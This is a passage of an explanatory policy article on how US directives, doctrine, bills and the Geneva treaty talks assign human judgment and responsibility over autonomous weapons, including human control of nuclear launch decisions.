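The current version of that policy is Department of Defense Directive 3000.09, reissued in 2023. It requires designers to build autonomous and semi-autonomous weapons so that commanders and operators can exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". It separately requires people who authorise, direct or operate the weapons to take appropriate care and follow the law of war, safety rules and rules of engagement. Neither rule sets a minimum time for a decision or a minimum amount of evidence.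 The Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (2026) notes that "appropriate levels" has lacked a clear definition.

The directive is more specific about equipment. Displays must make clear which actions the operator has to perform and which the system will. Such a display might have helped the Patriot officer who, in Hawley's account, readied the launchers in 2003 without realising that one would fire. Operators must also have clear procedures for switching functions on and off, and the relevant personnel must be able to audit and explain the technology.

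The United States avoids the word "control" because it could imply that a weapon needs constant human input. American delegates at the UN talks gave the example of an operator who controls every aspect of a weapon but presses the approval button by reflex. Firlej and Taeihagh report that, according to the delegates, this operator exercises little or no judgment, while a person can use automation to carry out their judgment.

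The officers who reportedly spent 20 seconds on each name from Lavender come close to the example, but it shows only that control without judgment is not enough. Good judgment before launch is little help if the facts change and the commander can't recall the drone. Firlej and Taeihagh, writing about the 2012 version, also note that the directive relies on direct control when a weapon cannot complete an engagement as its operator intended, since the weapon must then stop or request more input.

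Other governments use different wording, and The Cove, a professional website of the Australian Army, lists several examples. The British defence ministry's rules call for "appropriate human oversight", while its wider doctrine refers to meaningful human control through human involvement suited to the context. NATO's principles call for appropriate judgment and care, and add that "clear human responsibility shall apply". In September 2025, 42 states argued for meaningful human control in a joint statement at the UN talks. Australia did not join them. None of these phrases specifies how long an operator must look at a target, so governments that disagree about the wording might still approve the same weapon.

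### Who approves an autonomous weapon

Most American autonomous weapons need two rounds of senior approval. Before formal development, the under secretaries for policy and for research and engineering must approve the weapon, along with the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff. Before it enters service, the policy under secretary and the vice chairman must approve it again, this time with the under secretary for acquisition and sustainment. If its algorithms, missions, targets or operating environment change substantially from what they approved, the weapon must go through both rounds again. In Filler's example, the Army has tested an autonomous weapon in cities and wants to use it in the countryside. That could trigger a new review, but only if someone recognised that the change was substantial.

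Investigators should be able to learn from the approvals which officials accepted a weapon and what they knew about its faults, but the approvals do not make those officials answerable for a particular death. Outsiders also can't easily check the review process. Human Rights Watch reported that, as of 2019, no weapon was known to have gone through the review set up by the 2012 directive. In January 2023, a Pentagon official would not confirm whether any had, because he could not comment on individual systems.

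Semi-autonomous weapons do not need the senior review. Supervised autonomous weapons are also exempt if they defend bases and crewed vessels against very fast or very large attacks, or if they protect deployed drones and uncrewed ships. The last exemption is for non-lethal systems that disable equipment without physical force, such as by jamming it.

The exemptions for supervised defence cover only "materiel" targets, meaning things and not people. A Phalanx gun that shoots at missiles would qualify, but a gun that targets soldiers climbing a fence would not. It is less clear how the word applies to a crewed aircraft. Exempt weapons must still meet the rules on design, testing and careful use, and officials must document why a weapon is exempt.

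The directive also requires AI in weapons to be consistent with the Pentagon's strategy for responsible AI. A report by Congress's auditor, the Government Accountability Office, suggests that this does not always happen. According to KJZZ's *The Pentagon's guidelines for "responsible AI" aren't always followed, report shows* (2026), the auditors surveyed one official from each of ten AI projects, out of more than 300. Four said their project's requirements were not aligned with the department's six responsible-AI tenets, and three did not know whether anyone would continuously monitor the system after deployment. The office that teaches the tenets had filled three of its ten posts by February.

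Ten projects are too few to represent the rest, and some were at an early stage. The answers about monitoring are still worrying, because the armed services are supposed to monitor their weapons for changes that call for new tests. Without monitoring, they won't know when to test again. Alissa Czyz, who directed the review, also noted that the tenets come from a memo, not a formal department instruction.

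### AI that starts actions while people monitor

In April 2026, the Pentagon approved a new version of its targeting doctrine, the official procedures for choosing what to attack. The document is unclassified but not public. Bloomberg reviewed it, and NDTV carried the report.

The doctrine describes current systems as ones in which "a human initiates actions". A new chapter on the future describes systems in which AI initiates actions and people monitor them. The chapter adds that the speed of future warfare and adversaries' progress may require "completely autonomous systems".

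If "actions" includes attacks, this is a change from requiring human consent for an attack to allowing a human veto. But the word could cover much less, such as sending a drone to take a second look at a truck. The intended meaning is unclear from the published quotations.

When Bloomberg asked about the doctrine, a Pentagon official said that a human is "always in the loop for critical operational decisions" and that the department's AI does not autonomously select or strike targets. This can be consistent with the doctrine, since the official described the present and the chapter describes a possible future. It is harder to reconcile with the automatic modes of Phalanx and Aegis, unless the official did not consider their software AI or their shots critical decisions.

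The doctrine makes commanders responsible for "the priorities, effects, and timing" of attacks in their area and for compliance with the law of war, whatever automated tool they use. It identifies the responsible person more clearly than the directive does, but it gives commanders no specific means of controlling AI that acts before they do. The doctrine also warns against relying too heavily on AI without human oversight. It calls for clear ethical guidelines but, according to Bloomberg, does not supply them.

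### The June 2026 memorandum

The White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), which President Trump signed on 5 June, ordered a revision of Directive 3000.09 and a review every year after that. CSIS notes that the directive had never had a fixed revision cycle. Regular reviews should help the rules keep up with the technology, but they may complicate investigations, because a weapon could be approved under one version of the directive, enter service under a second and kill someone under a third.

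In a letter to Defense Secretary Hegseth, Senator Gallego asked how the Pentagon would reduce the risks if the new version sped up fielding, shortened testing or limited commanders' ability to exercise judgment. No new version appeared to be public by December. The Pentagon might have issued one without publishing it, as it did with the targeting doctrine.

The memorandum's "Accountability" section forbids the use of AI to censor speech, embed ideological bias or carry out unlawful surveillance, and makes commanders and agency heads responsible for meeting "these obligations". The section is not about mistaken attacks, and a commander whose drone hits the wrong truck has not obviously broken any of these obligations. The memorandum also creates no rights that a person could enforce in court against the government, so the truck driver's family could not sue under it.

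The White House requires military AI to be controllable. It defines this as the ability to monitor a system and its outcomes and take corrective action "as needed". The definition does not require that anyone be able to prevent a weapon's first shot. For example, a ship's crew could meet it by switching off a gun after it had fired at the wrong aircraft.

Suppliers have also tried to set limits. Anthropic wanted its contract to rule out the use of its technology in fully autonomous weapons and for surveillance of Americans, according to AP's *Trump calls for military to accelerate use of AI while protecting Americans* (2026). Hegseth insisted that the company allow any use the Pentagon considered lawful and sought to label it a supply chain risk, and Anthropic sued. Under the memorandum, agencies must now ensure, through contracts or other means, that no company can disable or substantially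 alter an AI system the military depends on without the government's knowledge and approval.

A supplier that is not allowed to restrict the use of its software has a stronger argument that the military alone should be responsible for how it is used. That argument would not excuse a supplier that hid a fault.

### H.R. 9729

Congress could replace some of these policies with law, which a defence secretary could not rewrite. The U.S. House of Representatives' *Human Authority Over Autonomous Weapons Act of 2026* (2026), or H.R. 9729, would make any use of force with an autonomous or AI-enabled system subject to "human command responsibility". The bill would require the Pentagon to set up procedures, but it would not create criminal liability for commanders.

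The bill would require the Pentagon to identify each commander or operator responsible for authorising, supervising and ending a use of force. This is more precise than most existing rules because it separates tasks that different people may perform. If the commander who authorised a drone attack had gone off duty, the record should show who could have stopped it. But the bill does not require that the supervisor have enough time or information to intervene, so the person identified could be blamed for an attack they had little control over.

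When the purpose is to kill, the second procedure would require "human oversight, approval, or a human-in-the-loop" in the decision to use the system. Any one of the three would be enough, so the requirement is fairly weak. A commander who permits drones to hunt tanks for an hour has arguably approved the decision to use them, even if nobody approves the individual attacks. Wesley and Poynton, in Small Wars Journal, welcome this flexibility. They fear that the Pentagon could interpret the requirement as rigidly requiring real-time approval, which might lead to civilian and American deaths.

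The last procedure looks much stricter. For five years after the bill became law, a commander or operator would have to verify "any target" using a secondary source, or data that did not come exclusively from AI. The bill doesn't specify whether they would have to check each individual target or only the area and type of target beforehand. A drone that found a tank by itself after losing its radio link could attack only if the beforehand check were enough, because nobody could check that particular tank. Unlike the five-second proposal, the bill also sets no minimum time for the check.

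A second source would have helped in the case of the farm truck if the operator had used the daylight camera. It might not have saved the school in Minab. People had created the database entry that listed the building as military, so an officer could have "verified" an AI recommendation against it and complied with the bill's rule about where data come from, even though the entry was out of date.

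H.R. 9729 exempts missile-defence systems, and other systems that intercept weapons used against the United States or its forces, from all three procedures. Speed may justify dropping the second-source check, since a crew with 13 seconds has no time for one. But it doesn't justify dropping the requirement to identify the responsible commander, which the Pentagon could do before the ship sails. The exemption also depends on the type of system rather than what it hits, so a Patriot battery that shot down a friendly aircraft, as two did in 2003, would presumably still be exempt. The directive's exemption is narrower because its rules on design and careful use still apply to the systems it exempts.

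The Pentagon would have to report to Congress within a year on how far the procedures had prevented or delayed the use of force. The report would show Congress the drawbacks of these checks, but the bill does not require a count of the wrongful attacks they prevented.

Don Beyer, a Democrat, introduced the bill on 16 July 2026 with three co-sponsors, including the Republican Tom Barrett. The official U.S. House record shows that it was referred to the Armed Services Committee. The bill will lapse unless it becomes law before this Congress ends in early January 2027.

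### The Senate's provisions

The Senate Armed Services Committee put its proposed rules in its draft of the annual defence act, which it finished on 10 June. In the draft, the committee urges the Pentagon to "maximize uses" of autonomous systems and AI. The draft would also require personnel to exercise appropriate levels of human judgment, whereas the Pentagon's directive requires only that a weapon's design allow it.

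According to the Arms Control Association, people would have to be able to supervise the weapons, stop them and take manual control. The weapons would also have to record the data and logic behind each choice of target. The Pentagon would collect reports of failures, unintended behaviour and near misses in one place. Reports of near misses could be especially useful because they would show how often crews catch a mistake in time.

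The Pentagon's testing office would have to make sure the weapons work in realistic conditions. However, the department's budget request would cut that office's funding by two-thirds, so it might have far fewer people to examine more weapons.

The draft would enable commanders and operators to exercise "ultimate human responsibility over the use of force". This keeps responsibility with people but does not divide it between the officer who sets a weapon's limits and the operator who watches it. Senator Adam Schiff's HALO Act would go further by giving a human commander the final say on any course of action an autonomous weapon takes, according to Gizmodo's *Democrats Want a Military AI Restriction Law Following Anthropic’s Pentagon Fallout*. In June, Barrett offered an amendment to the House defence bill (U.S. House of Representatives, *Amendment to Rules Committee Print 119–33*, 2026). It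 would forbid the use of AI in offensive lethal force by autonomous weapons without appropriate human judgment, but the defence secretary could waive the ban.

| Text | What a person must do | Who is responsible | Fast defensive systems | Status |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Directive 3000.09 | Use the weapon with care; designers must leave room for judgment | Senior officials approve the weapon, and users answer for their conduct | Supervised defence skips the senior review only | In force, unless an unpublished update has replaced it |
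| Targeting doctrine | Start actions now, perhaps monitor AI later | The commander of the area | No separate rule reported | Approved in April 2026, not public |
| H.R. 9729 | Oversee or approve lethal use and check targets against a second source | Commanders and operators whom the Pentagon identifies | Exempt from every procedure | Referred to committee in July 2026 |
| Senate committee draft | Exercise judgment, with the means to supervise and stop the weapon | Commanders and operators together | Existing review kept, presumably with its exemptions | Not law unless the final defence act includes it |

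Congress had not yet settled the final defence act in October. Another part of the Senate draft would create a separate command for robotic and autonomous systems with its own authority to test them, according to National Law Review's *Pentagon Seeks to Advance Autonomous Warfare Through Project Agincourt*. The House had no matching provision. On 30 September, before Congress had decided, Hegseth ordered officials to prepare such a command by October 2027. The same organisation might then both want the weapons and judge whether they were ready, which is a good reason to keep the independent testing office strong.

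### The talks in Geneva

Most countries want a treaty on automated weapon systems. They have discussed one for more than a decade under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a 1980 agreement with separate protocols on weapons such as mines and blinding lasers. Its members decide by consensus, so a single country can block a proposal.

Human Rights Watch reported that at the previous review conference, in 2021, the members agreed only to consider proposals and "elaborate" possible measures. It blamed Russia, the United States, India and Israel for preventing negotiations. The United States had proposed a voluntary code of conduct, which received little support.

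In September 2026, the convention's expert group agreed on elements of a possible instrument but not on whether it would bind states, according to Anews' *Why is the world struggling to regulate ‘killer robots’?* (2026). Supporters of a treaty disagreed about how good the text was. Human Rights Watch's *Global Treaty Needed to Combat Autonomous Weapons Threat* (2026) presents the text as a clear basis for negotiating a protocol within a year, while Løvold's *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons* (2026) calls it heavily watered down.

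The convention's members had already endorsed guiding principles in 2019. Under one of them, people must remain responsible for decisions to use weapons, because nobody can transfer accountability to a machine. Like NATO's principle, it rules out blaming the software but leaves open whether the operator, the commander or the supplier is responsible.

The review conference opened on 16 November. A clear majority supported negotiating a binding protocol by 2028, and about a dozen states wanted to finish in one year. Over the week, delegates weakened the text. By Thursday evening, "consider and formulate" had appeared as an alternative to "negotiate". On Friday, the proposed protocol became first a "framework protocol" and then an instrument with both binding and non-binding elements. At about 2 a.m. on Saturday, the draft still called on states to negotiate an instrument that included prohibitions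 and restrictions. By 3.30 a.m., delegates had removed the word "negotiate" and the prohibitions, and states agreed to "elaborate, by consensus, an instrument".

Løvold attributes the last two changes to Russia, whose chief delegate reportedly had no instructions from Moscow to accept negotiations of any kind. Løvold says the United States also helped weaken the text, but he gives less detail about its delegates' objections in the final hours. He supports a treaty, and the meeting he describes was closed. The Swiss broadcaster RTS separately reported that both countries opposed binding rules, according to Yeni Şafak's *Countries agree at UN talks to develop international 'killer robots' pact*.

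The experts now have two years to develop the instrument and recommend whether it should become a binding protocol. Izumi Nakamitsu, the UN's disarmament chief, called this a "significant achievement" and said that a binding agreement was still possible, according to Anews. The International Committee of the Red Cross regretted a missed opportunity, noting that 163 states had called for negotiations in a resolution that a UN General Assembly committee approved in October.

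The choice of verb probably matters less than the consensus rule, because Russia could have accepted "negotiate" and still rejected the finished treaty in 2028. NetNewsLedger's *UN-backed talks extend autonomous weapons discussions without binding rules* (2026) notes that the agreement creates no new restrictions by itself, and existing law still applies in the meantime.

Treaty supporters could negotiate outside the convention, as governments did when they banned anti-personnel landmines and cluster munitions. This would avoid the veto and probably allow stricter rules. But a treaty binds only the states that join it, and the United States and Russia, whose weapons are among those that worry campaigners most, have joined neither of those bans. A new ban without them might still influence what other countries buy and what their allies are willing to use.

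### What a treaty might prohibit

The Red Cross wants to ban autonomous weapons that have unpredictable effects or directly target people, and to restrict the rest. The campaign coalition Stop Killer Robots has a similar plan, which would ban weapons that target people or that people cannot meaningfully control.

The Red Cross plan would probably allow a ship's gun that fires only at missiles, with limits on its use. What the gun aims at and how predictably it behaves would matter more than its speed. The plan would ban the drones that reportedly hunted soldiers near Bakhmut.

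A ban on targeting people might not cover the drone that killed three people in Zaporizhzhia because, if investigators are right about its software, it was searching for a propane tank. To cover attacks like this, which are among the most likely to kill civilians, the treaty would have to restrict attacks on objects in places where people are likely to be nearby, or prohibit the drone as too unpredictable.

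These bans would make some cases of state responsibility easier to prove. A victim's government would need to show that the weapon was a prohibited type, but not what the operator believed. The bans alone would not establish any individual's guilt, but a treaty could also require states to prosecute people who knowingly use a prohibited weapon.

### Nuclear weapons

The United States and China have found it easier to agree about nuclear weapons. In November 2024, Presidents Joe Biden and Xi Jinping met in Lima and affirmed the need to keep the decision to use nuclear weapons under human control. Their statement is a political commitment with no system of inspection, and it does not specify who must decide or how much time that person needs.

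The Senate committee's draft would put a similar principle into American law by prohibiting the use of autonomy or AI for any decision to launch or detonate a nuclear weapon. It would still allow AI to help choose nuclear targets, but a separate bill from Senator Kirsten Gillibrand would ban that use.

The White House rule that kept a human in the loop for nuclear decisions came from guidance accompanying National Security Memorandum 25, which Biden signed in October 2024. In June, Trump's memorandum rescinded Biden's memorandum "and associated guidance", so the rule appears to have lapsed unless another policy repeats it. The classified annex ordered by Trump's memorandum might repeat it. If the rule has lapsed, a law on human control of nuclear decisions may matter more.

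The Lima statement and the Senate's text apply to the decision to launch, but not to the warning that leads to it. A president with ten minutes to respond and no way to check an AI system's report of incoming missiles would still make the decision personally, so a launch based on a false alarm would not violate either one.
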